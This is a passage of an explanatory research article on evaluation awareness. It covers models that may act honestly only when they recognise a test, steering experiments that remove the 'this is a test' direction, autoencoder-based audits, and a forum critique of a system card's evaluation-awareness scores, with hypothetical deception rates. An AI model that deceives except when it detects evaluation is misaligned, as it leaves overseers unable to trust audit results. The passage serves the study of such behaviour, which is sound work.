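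Selection bias probably also explains a small part of the difference. Herbster and colleagues appear to have chosen the best layer and strength using the same scenarios that produced their self-report scores, which would make those scores somewhat inflated. They did not use MASK, Among Us or AuditBench to make that choice, so it can't explain the large gains there.

### When the model knows it is being tested

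All of these tests assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere, but a model may be honest because it recognises the test. If researchers can find the direction that represents "this is a test", they can use steering to remove it, run the same scenarios again and compare how often the model deceives. Herbster and colleagues list evaluation awareness among the problems they have yet to try.

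Developers already measure whether a model represents its situation as an evaluation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together, one to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from the description. Anthropic used this method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which the model represented the situation as an evaluation but did not mention this in its reply.

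*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the safety report published with the model) covers whether the model noticed it was being tested, but not what effect noticing had. In Anthropic's audits, an investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more means that evidence from the model's internals connects the awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

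cheema reads the card as giving little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. The 43% figure would be alarming if the awareness were suppressing deception, but much less so if it mostly made the model remark on the artificial set-up and carry on as usual. A steering experiment could distinguish these cases if it included the usual control, random vectors that disturb the model equally. Suppose a model deceives in 2% of audit scenarios, in 9% with the evaluation direction removed, and in 8% with the random vectors. Nearly all of the rise would then come from the disturbance, and the audit's 2% would be a fair estimate. If the random vectors instead left the rate at 2%, the audit would have missed more than three quarters of the deception.
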